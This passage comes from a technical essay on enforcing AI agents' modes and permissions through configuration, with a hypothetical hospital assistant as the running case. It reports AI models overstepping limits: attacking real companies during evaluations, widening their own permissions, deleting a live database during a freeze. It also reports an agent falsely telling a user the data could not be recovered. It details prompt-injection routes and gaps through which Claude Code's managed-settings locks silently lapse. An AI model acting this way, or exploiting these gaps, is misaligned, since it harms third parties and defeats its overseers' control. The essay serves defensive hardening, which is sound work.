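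A declared mode can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into a computer on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

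Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence about other agents, because these models had instructions to attack computers and ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

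In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

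Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. The internal model, the newest of the three, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents with different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

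The models had an open internet connection from the start in all of these runs, so no mode was switched. The environment was "offline" only according to a sentence in the prompt, which described the environment but did not forbid anything. The false description probably made matters worse, because a model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. This resembles a mode error, except that the people running the system were also mistaken.

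The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the models from going online.

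Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it acknowledges that the line between the two is not sharp. This is the company's assessment of its own products, and about a month later it was still planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The connection should not have been there, so the operational failure is hard to dispute. But Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, which is a reason not to rely on the model as a backup when the network limit is missing.

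OpenAI's test environment, by contrast, did have a barrier, but the models got through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Checking for an open connection beforehand would have caught Anthropic's mistake but might not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's barrier. A hospital should at least try to reach an outside address from the ward server before the assistant sees any patient records, and again after every update.

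### Which locks would have worked

| Route | What changed | Lock that would have stopped it | Lock that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text leads an agent to edit its settings (Copilot) | The setting that required approval for actions | A settings file that the agent's account cannot write to | A prompt prohibition, or a review after the edit has taken effect |
| Other software starts the agent (Nx) | The launch options of a new copy of the agent | An administrator's ban on the permissive mode that also covers launch options, though the malware could still search files itself | A read-only settings file that launch options can override |
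| A downloaded project supplies settings (Claude Code) | The mode in which the agent started | An administrator's setting that projects cannot override | Fixing the mode at startup, if startup includes reading the project's file |
| The local model fails (hospital example) | The model that received the request | A network block on the server's outbound connections | A read-only settings file that already allows the fallback |
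| An operator leaves the network open (Anthropic) | Nothing, because the connection was open from the start | A network block that someone had tested from inside the environment | A statement in the prompt, or a lock on the settings file |

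## An experiment on agents that can edit their own limits

GitHub Copilot could turn off its own approval requests because it could write to the file that controlled them. Some agent software makes this easier by giving the agent a tool for changing its own configuration, so that a user can ask for a new feature in conversation. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) measured how often models use such a tool to widen their own permissions while handling ordinary requests, and compared prohibitions in the prompt with a check made when the agent tries to write a change.

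An earlier incident prompted the experiment. An agent asked to create a file gave itself write access to the whole home directory to do so. This is worse than a single bad action because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, an agent that acquires a new capability widens what it may do for the rest of the session.

### Which settings the agent may change

Hossain and Mahmud tested their own agent software, where the tool is called `config_set`. They sort the software's settings into three classes. A *capability* setting grants an ability, such as using a particular tool. A *scope* setting determines where the agent may act and who may reach it. A *gate* setting controls one of the checks that enforce those limits. They think the agent may change its own capability settings, but someone above it should control the scope and gate settings.

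A write-time check called the *containment floor* protects six settings with six hand-written rules. When the agent calls `config_set`, ordinary code inside the tool compares the requested change with the rules and decides, without involving a model, whether to allow it. The tool then either saves the change or refuses it and tells the agent why.

This division would not be enough for the hospital. Enabling a new tool counts as a capability, so the agent may do it, but a tool that sends messages is one of the differences between CONNECTED and LOCAL. On the ward, the rules would also have to cover the model and the list of tools.

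### The requests and the defences

The experiment used eighteen requests. Six *direct* requests named a protected setting and asked for a forbidden value. Six *indirect* requests described only a goal the agent could reach by changing a protected setting. Six *control* requests asked for changes the agent was allowed to make.

In pilot runs, the frontier model changed no settings because it followed an instruction in the `config_set` description never to configure anything "on your own initiative". Hossain and Mahmud therefore rewrote the requests so that each one gave some form of permission to change settings. Their results apply to agents whose users have approved changes in general, and provide little evidence of how often an agent would change its settings unasked.

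The models handled the requests under six arrangements:

- no protection
- a prompt prohibition that listed the protected settings by name
- a prompt prohibition that described the forbidden effects
- a prompt prohibition that did both
- the write-time check
- the write-time check as it ships with the software

The frontier model, which an appendix lists as GPT-5.6, received each request six times, or three times with the combined prohibition. A small open model with three billion parameters received each request once.

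For every case, the researchers recorded whether the model attempted a protected change and whether the tool saved it. They took this from the tool call and the settings file, not from what the model told the user. This mattered in one case, where the model removed a gate and then told the user that it couldn't.

### A laptop on the same wifi

In one indirect request, a user wanted to reach the agent's API, the interface other programs use to access it, from a laptop on the same wifi. By default, the API listens at 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The user never mentioned `server.host`, the setting that controls this address.

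1. The model reads the request and works out that the API has to accept connections from other machines.
2. It calls `config_set` to change `server.host` to an address that the network can reach.
3. Without protection, the tool saves the change. The laptop can now connect, and so can any other device on the wifi.
4. With the write-time check, the tool refuses the change, and the API stays at 127.0.0.1.

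The unprotected model opened the service to the network in 5 of 6 passes. With the check in place, the model could still do the permitted part of such a request. In one case, it told the user it had enabled the API but nobody could change the address from within a conversation.

The tool receives only a call from the model, which doesn't show whether the idea for the change came from the owner, a colleague or a web page that the agent read a minute earlier. The software's refusal message about who may contact the agent gives the model the same reason: an agent that could widen that list "could be talked into widening it by the very message it is reading". Someone who lives alone might still reasonably call the refusal a failure, because the user asked for the laptop to connect and the model found the right setting. An owner who wants the API on the wifi can make the change outside the conversation.

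### What the prohibitions stopped

| Protection | Direct requests | Indirect requests | All protected requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 25 of 72 |
| Prompt naming the settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 10 of 72 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 of 72 |
| Prompt doing both | | | 4 of 36 |
| Write-time check, both versions and both models | | | 0 of 167 |

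The table shows the number of cases in which the tool saved a protected value. All rows except the last are for the frontier model. The combined prohibition was tested in a separate session, in which the unprotected model saved a protected value in 12 of 36 cases.

Each of the two simpler prohibitions stopped one kind of request completely and made no measurable difference to the other. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that whether a prohibition works depends on how the request is worded. If the prompt forbids changing `server.host` and the user asks to change `server.host`, the model can match one to the other. If the user talks about a laptop, the match is harder to see. When the prompt describes effects instead, the model has more trouble recognizing a request that names the setting.

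This explanation is probably too simple, judging by their own counts for each setting. Each setting in this table had twelve cases under each arrangement.

| Setting | What it limits | No protection | Prompt naming settings | Prompt describing effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | Where the agent may write | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `allowFrom` | Who may message it | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `server.host` | Where its API listens | 10 | 0 | 2 |
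| `server.tokenEnv` | How callers of the API authenticate | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| `policy.deny` | What the agent must never do | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| `onMutate` | The gate on risky writes | 6 | 2 | 6 |

When the prompt named the settings, the model never opened the API to the network, even for the wifi request, which did not mention `server.host`. The list therefore helped with that indirect request, but the total for indirect requests stayed about the same because the model changed other settings more often, mainly the authentication setting. With only six wordings of each kind of request, one wording can shift the total a lot.

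The researchers acknowledge that repeated passes of the same request are not independent, and they estimate that each group of 36 cases is worth closer to six independent ones. A difference between 8 and 10 is therefore not meaningful. The drop from 17 to 0 is much harder to attribute to chance, and it appeared in both runs of the experiment. The list of settings did not help the small model, which saved a protected value in 8 of 11 cases with the list and 7 of 12 without it. A pilot on two other models showed the same overall pattern, but it used only a single pass.

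Other evidence suggests that models are sensitive to how a prompt states a limit. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to do, but it did so in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. This is a good reason to write the limits down. But Qu and colleagues think the agents were matching the text of the statement and had stopped working out the boundary for themselves, which would make them prone to overstepping wherever the statement is incomplete.

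### Counting blocked attempts

With the write-time check, the models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases, or 39%. Without protection, the frontier model saved such a change in 35% of cases. The check apparently did little to prevent attempts, but it stopped them from succeeding.

A count of saved changes would have hidden this. Suppose the hospital tests two versions of its assistant and neither ever switches to CONNECTED, but one never tries to, while the other tries every morning and the tool refuses. A software update or a forgotten rule could let the second version send patient letters to the cloud, and the hospital would want to know why it keeps trying.

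A zero can also mean that nothing tested the safeguard. Hossain and Mahmud's software has a separate test in which the agent reads six web pages containing hostile instructions. Across three runs on two models, the agent attempted none of the instructions, so the gate that blocks risky writes had nothing to block. In the main experiment, the code guarantees the zero, and the 65 refusals confirm that the models triggered it.

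Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, had already measured attempts separately from outcomes. They gave two older open models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one group of tasks, which required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers. When the software let them through, the model completed a forbidden transfer in 41% of cases. The difference between these figures is hard to interpret because they come from separate runs. But an evaluator who saw only the blocked runs and counted only completed transfers would have reported no forbidden transfers.

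Counting attempts overstates the harm, however. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks each tool call against a formal policy. The guard stopped 1,702 calls across two guarded versions of a customer-service test. A replay of the unguarded runs showed that at least 33 forbidden calls had gone through and changed something. An agent can try the same forbidden call repeatedly, and many calls would have failed anyway.

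For the ward, a count of attempts to change `mode` should also include attempts to replace the whole settings file, because a narrow definition can undercount violations. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), planted text asked agents to delete files while another record told them to preserve a certain folder. Averaged across models, agents violated this in 1.21% of trials when only calls naming that folder were counted. The figure rises to 12.9% with calls that named a folder above it, since on a real computer these would normally delete the protected folder too.

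### Ways around the check

Six rules about named settings might miss a change that has the same effect under another name. Hossain and Mahmud first tried seventeen such changes by hand, including capitalised names, an old location for a setting, and protected settings placed inside a larger block. The tool refused nine and saved eight. The only kind of saved change that mattered was turning on the shell.

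The researchers then wrote seventeen new requests to find gaps. Some asked for a forbidden change without naming the setting, and others added a second message that rejected the refusal and insisted on the result. Without protection, the frontier model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the check, it tried to do so in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded. This search covered a single run, and people who had not designed the check might have found a way past it.

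The shell is a serious gap, as it was with SuperLocalMemory, because an agent can use it to edit the settings file without calling `config_set`. The check lets the agent turn the shell on, effective at the next start, because that counts as a capability. The model did so in all five valid passes of a request to stop refusing certain actions. Hossain and Mahmud say that anyone relying on the check must not allow a shell, but their own rules leave that choice to the agent. Putting the settings file where the agent's account can't reach it would prevent these edits.

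*AuthorityLens* (2026) found a similar problem in OpenCode, a coding agent with separate planning and building modes. The planning mode restricts the built-in file editor but keeps the shell. The researchers listed outcomes such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and tested which were possible in each mode. The two modes gave the same result for every outcome.

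### Removing the mode switch

A smaller experiment in Hossain and Mahmud's appendix closely resembles the ward's situation. Their software can start an agent in a read-only phase with five tools, plus `phase_set`, which moves it to a phase with five more tools. The 24 tasks required the agent either to read something first or to do nothing.

GPT-5.6 chose correctly in 44 of 48 cases (91.7%) when it had `phase_set`, and in 100% when it didn't. All four mistakes were calls to `phase_set` in tasks where it should have done nothing. Removing a sentence that advertised the extra tools made no difference, so having `phase_set` available seems to have been enough to cause the mistakes. Four mistakes are too few to estimate a rate.

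With all ten tools available from the start, GPT-5.6 twice changed something when it shouldn't have, and the small model did so six times, for example by sending an email. Without the extra tools or the switch, neither model could make such changes. But the small model scored slightly lower without the switch than with it (66.7% against 70.8%), and the test left out thirteen tasks that required the agent to write something, which an agent locked in the read-only phase could not have done.

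A study of MCP tools, summarised in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), produced a larger difference. When only the prompt told agents which tools they could use, they made unauthorised calls in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases. A list of permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4% and 37%. When a filter removed the other tools before the agent saw them, the rate was zero.

### Enforcement outside the model in other studies

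Leong's study tests both a prompt prohibition and a barrier outside the model. In one experiment, the prompt gave the agent read-only access, and a user asked it to delete something. None of the three models did. Leong then added a note to the agent's stored memory claiming that its permissions had been temporarily raised. GPT-4.1-mini made the forbidden call in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 of 50, and GPT-5.5 in none. In a different test, GPT-5.5 ignored planted text full of words such as "OVERRIDE", but it attempted the deletion in 84% of trials when the text calmly described routine maintenance.

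The barrier was a program that checked a signature on each stored note before the model saw it, and checked each deletion against the one folder where deletion was allowed. In 1,350 trials, no file outside that folder was deleted. The program rejected the notes in 750 of these trials before any model saw them. In the other 600, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder, 34 of which used a link that sat inside the folder but pointed outside it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

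The barrier did not protect files inside the permitted folder, where text with a valid signature led the agents to delete files in 31 of 42 trials. The hospital would have the same problem with a locked LOCAL mode. A letter could still make a summary wrong, even though the mode can keep the letter's text inside the building.

Leong says the barrier trials check that the code works and do not estimate how well it would withstand a determined attacker. In October 2026, he warned readers not to cite the headline results of the first version, published in August, after finding that he had misinterpreted some of his measurements. Nobody has independently replicated the corrected results.

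Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, also measured how enforcement affects the share of tasks that agents complete. They work for Redpanda, a data company whose product uses the design they tested. A program between the agent and simulated business software removed protected data and blocked forbidden actions. Failures fell from 57.6% of trials with prompts alone to 0.2% with the program. The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The agents had completed some of the lost tasks by using data they shouldn't have seen, and the share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

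A guard can interfere much less with agents' work. In the *LEANGUARD* test, agents succeeded at 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 70.9% with one that explained its refusals, a difference that could easily be chance. When the guard refused without an explanation, success was 68.9%. Hossain and Mahmud also wrote their refusals for a model to read, and their agents made the permitted changes about as often with the check as without it.

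### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent to stop making changes, but on the ninth day of the project, Tom's Hardware reports, he discovered that it had deleted a live database during what he called a "code and action freeze". The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry records that the agent had received repeated instructions not to change anything.

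Most of what is known comes from Lemkin, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. On his account, the freeze was an instruction in the prompt, and the agent could still delete the database. A freeze set in the configuration might have given the agent a read-only database login, and the deletion would then have failed however the model interpreted its instructions.

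The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025). This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it does. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature for database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to a press report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Anyone checking whether a freeze has held should look at the database and its logs before asking the agent.

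## How configuration files make a setting final

A rule in a configuration file restricts an agent only if no other setting overrides it. Most programs read the same setting from several places and compute one *effective value*, the one they use. An administrator who writes `mode: local` in one file cannot tell whether the mode is locked until she knows how the program treats the other files.

### Choosing one value

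A program usually starts with a built-in default that other sources can replace. Claude Code ranks five such sources, from lowest to highest: the user's own settings, the settings a team shares in a project folder, the user's personal settings for that project, settings given on the command line at launch, and *managed settings*, which an organisation deploys to its staff's machines.

Anthropic illustrates the order of precedence with the one-line tips that Claude Code displays while the model works. If a developer turns the tips off in her user settings but her team's project file turns them on, she sees them in that project. She can turn them off again in her personal file for the project, and then back on for one session with a launch option. If her organisation's managed settings turn them on, she can't turn them off in her own files or launch settings.

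Under the *last value wins* rule, the program reads the sources from lowest to highest rank and keeps the last value it finds. A managed value is final, whether it is stricter or looser than the values below it, because nothing ranks above it.

Some settings don't follow this order. If a user sets the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` before starting Claude Code, it overrides the `model` setting in any file. `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only when no file sets `model`. Claude Code combines most lists across files, such as the list of tools that need no approval. An administrator therefore has to look up how the program treats each setting she wants to lock.

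### How precedence went wrong in OpenHands

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains why the developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, abandoned the first version's configuration system. People could start the agent from the command line, a web page, GitHub or a hosted service. The developers had added these entry points one at a time, and each had its own rules for which settings took precedence and changed configuration values in place. As a result, two runs with identical parameters could behave differently.

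Later attempts to unify the rules added more layers of overrides. The system grew to more than 140 fields, 15 classes and 2,800 lines of code, and small changes often caused failures in unrelated places. Wang and colleagues don't report that anyone gained extra permissions this way. But a hospital that tested LOCAL from such a system's web page would know little about how the same settings behaved from the command line.

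In the second version, the program checks the configuration of the agent, its tools and its model when it creates them, and they cannot change afterwards. Everything that changes is in a single record, the conversation state. Failures caused by the system itself fell by 61% in a 15-day comparison of the two versions in real use. The developers redesigned much more than the configuration, so this figure doesn't show how much the configuration contributed.

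An unchangeable configuration does not fully lock the operating mode. The confirmation policy, which sets when the system asks for the user's approval, can still change because it is part of the conversation state. The model component can also be a router, which chooses a model for each request. A hospital could fix the router before startup, and one letter might still go to the local model and the next to the cloud.

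### Strictest value wins

Under *strictest value wins*, the rank of a source doesn't matter. Number the possible modes from strict to permissive, and let *c*ᵢ be the most permissive mode that source *i* accepts. A source that does not mention the setting counts as accepting the widest mode. The program computes a cap

*C* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

and runs a requested mode *r* only if *r* ≤ *C*.

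If someone adds another source, the new cap is min(*C*, *c*ₙ₊₁), which cannot be greater than *C*. The added source can therefore narrow the mode or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it, no matter who wrote the source. Under a last-value-wins rule, a new source at the top replaces the old value even if the new value is looser.

Claude Code's `maxEffortLevel` setting limits how much reasoning a model puts into a request. According to Anthropic's settings reference, the lowest cap from any level applies. If the organisation sets "high", the project sets "medium" and the user sets "max", the cap is "medium". Under a last-value-wins rule, the cap would be the organisation's "high".

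The calculation keeps the requested mode separate from the cap so that a program can start in LOCAL when nobody requests another mode, while the administrator's cap limits which modes anyone can request. If the LOCAL default also acted as the cap, nobody could run CONNECTED, even in the office. If the default applied only when no source set a mode, and there were no separate cap, the first source to set one could switch the program to a wider mode.

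The guarantee holds when a source is added, but not when one is missing. If the hospital's policy file supplied the lowest cap and somebody deletes the file, the minimum rises. The guarantee also covers only the sources that enter the calculation, so a variable like `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` would override the cap if the program read it afterwards.

Modes often don't fit on a single scale. LOCAL permits the small model and CONNECTED permits the large one, so neither list of models contains the other. The equivalent of taking the minimum is then taking the intersection, so the program permits something only if every source does. Adding a source can only remove items from the intersection. If the intersection is empty, for instance because one source permits only the local model and another only the cloud model, the program should refuse to start.

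Claude Code usually combines lists from different files by adding them together. A blocking rule in any file takes effect, because Claude Code checks blocking rules before rules that allow an action. But each file can also add to the list of allowed actions. An administrator can prevent this with `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules in users' and projects' files. This includes blocking rules, so she should first copy any she relies on into the managed settings.

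The drawback of letting the strictest value win is that any settings file, including a project's, can stop Claude Code's file tools from reading outside the working folders, and no other file can lift the block. A hostile project could use this to hinder the developer, but not to give the agent more access.

### Where Claude Code finds its policy

Managed settings can themselves come from several places. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* ranked four sources in August 2026.

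| Rank | Source | Where the policy is | When a running session checks for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote settings | Anthropic's admin console, or a gateway that the organisation runs | Every hour |
| 2 | Device-management policy | A macOS configuration profile, or the machine-wide part of the Windows registry | Every 30 minutes |
| 3 | Managed settings files | `managed-settings.json` and an optional folder of further files, in a system folder | When a file changes |
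| 4 | User registry | The user's own part of the Windows registry | Every 30 minutes |

The user can write to the fourth source, so it cannot stop her from changing a setting. Claude Code reads it only when no other managed source sets a policy. It is meant for organisations that cannot write to the machine-wide registry, and they can use it to distribute defaults.

When a machine has more than one of these sources, the `managedSourcesBehavior` setting determines how Claude Code uses them. Under the default, `"first-wins"`, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that sets at least one policy key and ignores the others, except for certain keys that it reads from every administrator-controlled source. Ordinary precedence instead chooses a value separately for each key.

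The alternative is `"merge"`, which needs version 2.1.242 or later. Claude Code then reads the first three sources together and treats each kind of key differently:

- For locks, it applies the strictest value that any source sets.
- For most lists, including allowed actions, it combines the entries.
- For lists such as `availableModels`, which restricts the choice of model, it takes the whole list from the highest-ranked source that has one.
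- For some keys, such as the default permission mode, it reads only the highest-ranked source.
- For other keys, it takes the value from the highest-ranked source that sets one.

Only the locks follow the minimum rule. A longer `availableModels` list in a higher source replaces a shorter one in a lower source, and the policy also includes actions that a lower source allows. Anthropic recommends `"merge"` only if administrators control every source below the highest one.

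The last value read also wins within the third source. Several teams can put files in the policy folder, and Claude Code reads them in alphabetical order. If `10-security.json` sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` to true and `20-research.json` sets it to false, the result is false. To prevent this, the security team would have to give its file a name that comes later in the alphabetical order.

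### A lock that disappears

Suppose the hospital's software developers use Claude Code to maintain the ward assistant. The IT department puts a `managed-settings.json` file on each developer's machine. The file sets `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"`, which prevents anyone from entering `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all approval requests. Months later, the records office asks for conversation transcripts to be deleted after seven days instead of the usual thirty. A different administrator sets `cleanupPeriodDays` to 7 in Anthropic's console and doesn't include the bypass setting there.

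The next time a developer starts Claude Code, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks at the remote settings, which rank highest, and finds `cleanupPeriodDays`.
2. Under `"first-wins"`, one policy key is enough to select this source, so Claude Code skips the file from the IT department.
3. It checks the skipped file for the few keys that it reads from every source. The bypass lock is not among those that Anthropic lists.
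4. The settings reference gives the lock's default as unset, so nothing now prevents the developer from entering `bypassPermissions`.

| Rule for combining the two sources | Does the bypass lock apply? |
|---|---|
| `"first-wins"` | No |
| `"merge"` | Yes, because it is a lock and the strictest value applies |
| Last value wins, separately for each key | Yes, because the console sets no value for it |
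| Minimum over sources | Yes |

Nobody made an obvious mistake, and the second administrator was trying to protect patients' data. The switch still happens silently because Claude Code gives no warning about the skipped file.

Whether a developer can use the bypass mode may depend on how they log in. In August 2026, Claude Code did not fetch the remote settings if the session reached the model through another company's service. It would then start with the next source, select the IT department's file and block the bypass mode. The same developer could still have the mode available on the same machine with a login that fetched the remote settings.

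Part of the lost policy might also still apply. If the file had turned on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which limits sandboxed commands to network addresses the administrator has approved, that limit would remain because Claude Code reads the setting from every administrator's source. A quick test of the network limit would then suggest that the file was working, even though other parts of the policy had been lost.

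The IT department could set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"` in the console. Setting it in the file would not work, because Claude Code reads this key only from the highest-ranked source that has any relevant setting. A simpler precaution is to repeat the lock in every source. The lock has only one valid value, so the copies can't conflict, and it then applies under all four rules.

### Invalid and missing settings

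In August 2026, Claude Code applied none of the rules in a managed file that was not valid JSON, the text format these settings use. One missing comma would have removed every rule in the IT department's file, including the bypass lock. Claude Code would have reported the error, read the other settings sources and started as usual.

Anthropic later reversed this. Claude Code now won't start if it can read a managed file but can't parse it as JSON, even when another source supplies a valid policy. The same applies to a malformed device-management policy. This makes the file considerably better as a lock, but one bad file sent to every machine will now prevent all the developers from using Claude Code.

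If the file is valid but one value in it is not, the outcome depends on the key.

| Key with an invalid value | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| `allowedMcpServers` (permitted tool servers) | Permits none |
| `availableModels` | Permits only the default model |
| `forceLoginOrgUUID` (which organisation's accounts may log in) | Lets nobody log in |
| `requiredMinimumVersion` and `requiredMaximumVersion` | Ignores the limit |

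The first three fail closed, but the version limits *fail open*, meaning the program runs without the restriction. Anthropic chose this so that a faulty policy could not stop Claude Code from starting across an organisation.

Before version 2.1.282, if an administrator set the bypass lock to `"disabled"` instead of `"disable"`, Claude Code dropped the whole `permissions` block, including the rules blocking access to particular files. Newer versions treat an unreadable lock as switched on. If Claude Code can't read a list of blocked actions, it also doesn't apply the list of allowed actions, so that permissions don't take effect without their accompanying restrictions.

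These protections only work if every developer has a new enough version. An administrator can require one with `requiredMinimumVersion`, but a typo in that key removes the requirement. Older versions then start, and they handle other typos less strictly. It would be sensible to test this key on one machine before relying on it.

The stricter way to handle an invalid setting is not always obvious. If `disableAllHooks` has an invalid value, Claude Code leaves *hooks* (automatic commands) on, because disabling them all would include those that the organisation's own policy uses. If the list of blocked tool servers is completely unreadable, Claude Code ignores it, because blocking every server would affect servers that the policy never named. A vendor has to decide how to handle invalid values for each key, so an administrator has to look each one up.

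If `managed-settings.json` is missing, rather than invalid, Claude Code runs without it and reports no failure. Every session also starts without the file's rules if the operating system won't let Claude Code read it and no other administrator's source supplies a policy. An administrator could cause this while trying to improve security by making the file readable only by the machine's administrator account, because Claude Code then can't read it when a developer starts the program. Developers should be able to read the file but not write to it.

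If the network is down and Claude Code can't fetch its remote settings, it normally continues with a saved copy, or without them if it has none. According to Anthropic, the key `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes it exit instead. Administrators can set this key in the local file, because Claude Code reads it from every source they control. Similarly, if the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the administrator has also set `failIfUnavailable`.

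An organisation that wants stricter handling can supply a *policy helper*, a program that computes the managed settings at startup. Claude Code repairs small errors in the helper's output but does not start if any invalid value remains. But the output replaces the other managed sources, so a lock missing from it does not apply, even if a settings file still contains that lock.

The ward assistant should not start after any of these errors. A company with ten thousand developers might reasonably choose differently for a setting that controls transcript storage.

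### Reading the status display

A developer or administrator can type `/status` in Claude Code to see which managed source it selected. In the hospital example, the "Setting sources" line would include "Enterprise managed settings (remote)", and the "Skipped sources" line would list the IT department's file. With `"merge"`, the first line would instead show "(remote + file, merged)".

The second line helps distinguish two problems that look the same to a developer. If the file appears under "Skipped sources", it reached the machine but a higher-ranked source replaced it. If neither line mentions the file, it may be in the wrong folder or contain no policy keys. In August 2026, invalid JSON could also be the cause. Another command, `claude doctor`, lists the individual values that Claude Code rejected.

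When the label "Enterprise managed settings" is followed by "(HKCU)", the policy comes from the user's own part of the Windows registry, so the developer may have written it herself.

The display also lists only the sources of settings, not their values or which file supplied each key. Someone who sees "(remote)" can't tell from it that the remote policy lacks the bypass lock. A better check is for the IT department to try the launch option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` on a test machine after every policy change. Claude Code rejects that option while the lock applies, so if it accepts the option, the lock is missing.

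### Who can still get around the lock

A developer with administrator rights on her own machine can edit the managed file, but device-management software can restore it on a schedule, which limits how long her edit lasts. Edits to the saved copy of the remote settings last only until Claude Code replaces that copy at the next successful fetch.

Managed settings also bind only Claude Code. The developer can call the same model from another program, and the bypass lock doesn't affect OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI on the same laptop. Codex has its own settings file, `requirements.toml`, which PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* pairs with Claude Code's. VS Code also has separate settings, as the earlier attacks on Copilot showed. A hospital that permits several agents has to write its policy and repeat the bypass test for each one, since a rule that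 works under one product's precedence order may not work under another's.

Even within Claude Code, the policy doesn't reach every session. A session that runs on Anthropic's servers can't read a file on the developer's laptop, so it needs remote settings from the console. Sessions in Cowork, a feature of the desktop app for work other than programming, also run on Claude Code but never fetch settings from the console, so they need the local file. An organisation that uses both kinds of session needs its locks in the file and the console.

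The model is the easiest thing to leave unlocked by mistake. A managed `model` setting determines only which model a session starts with, and the user can choose another with the `--model` launch option or the `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` environment variable. If the hospital specified LOCAL's model in a setting like this one, users could still switch to a different model.

To restrict the choice of model, an administrator has to set `availableModels`, but this leaves two gaps. The model menu includes a "Default" option, which can lead to a model outside the list unless the administrator also sets `enforceAvailableModels`. An entry for `claude-opus-5` also permits later versions whose names begin the same way, such as Opus 5.5, so when Anthropic releases one, developers can select a model that nobody at the hospital has evaluated. Setting `availableModelsMatch` to `"exact"` prevents this, but requires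 version 2.1.283 or later.

That default suits a company that wants its developers to have the newest models, but an organisation that approved a specific model and keeps the default is in effect approving the vendor's future releases in advance.

### Policy changes during a session

Claude Code applies most policy changes, including permission changes, without a restart, so a security team can block a tool in running sessions by editing the managed file.

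Managed settings restrict users but not administrators, who can use the same mechanism to widen permissions. If an administrator deletes the bypass lock from the file, running sessions pick up that change too. Anthropic warns that anyone with the Owner or Primary Owner role can change the settings for all users in the console. Someone who stole an Owner's account could therefore remove a lock that existed only in the console, and connected sessions would receive the change within about an hour.

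If a remote policy adds a hook or certain environment variables, a developer in an interactive session has to accept the change before it takes effect. This gives her some protection if an Owner account is stolen, but removing a lock doesn't require her acceptance. Other keys, including the minimum version, apply only when a session starts, so a session left open for weeks can continue on a version that the organisation no longer permits.

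A program could combine hot reload with the one-way lock described earlier by treating its current cap as one more source:

*C*(new) = min(*C*(current), *C*(policy))

Only a restart could then raise the cap.

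## One-way switches in the operating system and firmware

Since version 5.4, released in 2019, Linux has included *kernel lockdown*, which restricts access to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every other program. An administrator can make lockdown stricter while the machine runs, but relaxing it requires a restart.

If the hospital keeps the assistant's settings in a file that the assistant's account cannot write to, it relies on the kernel to block writes. On an ordinary Linux machine, though, the administrator account, *root*, can change the running kernel. Matthew Garrett, who worked on lockdown for seven years, explains on his blog, mjg59, that root could load extra code into the kernel or write directly to its memory, then install a program that repeats the change every time the machine starts. An attacker with root access could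 remove the check that protects the file this way.

### The three levels of lockdown

| Level | What root cannot do |
|---|---|
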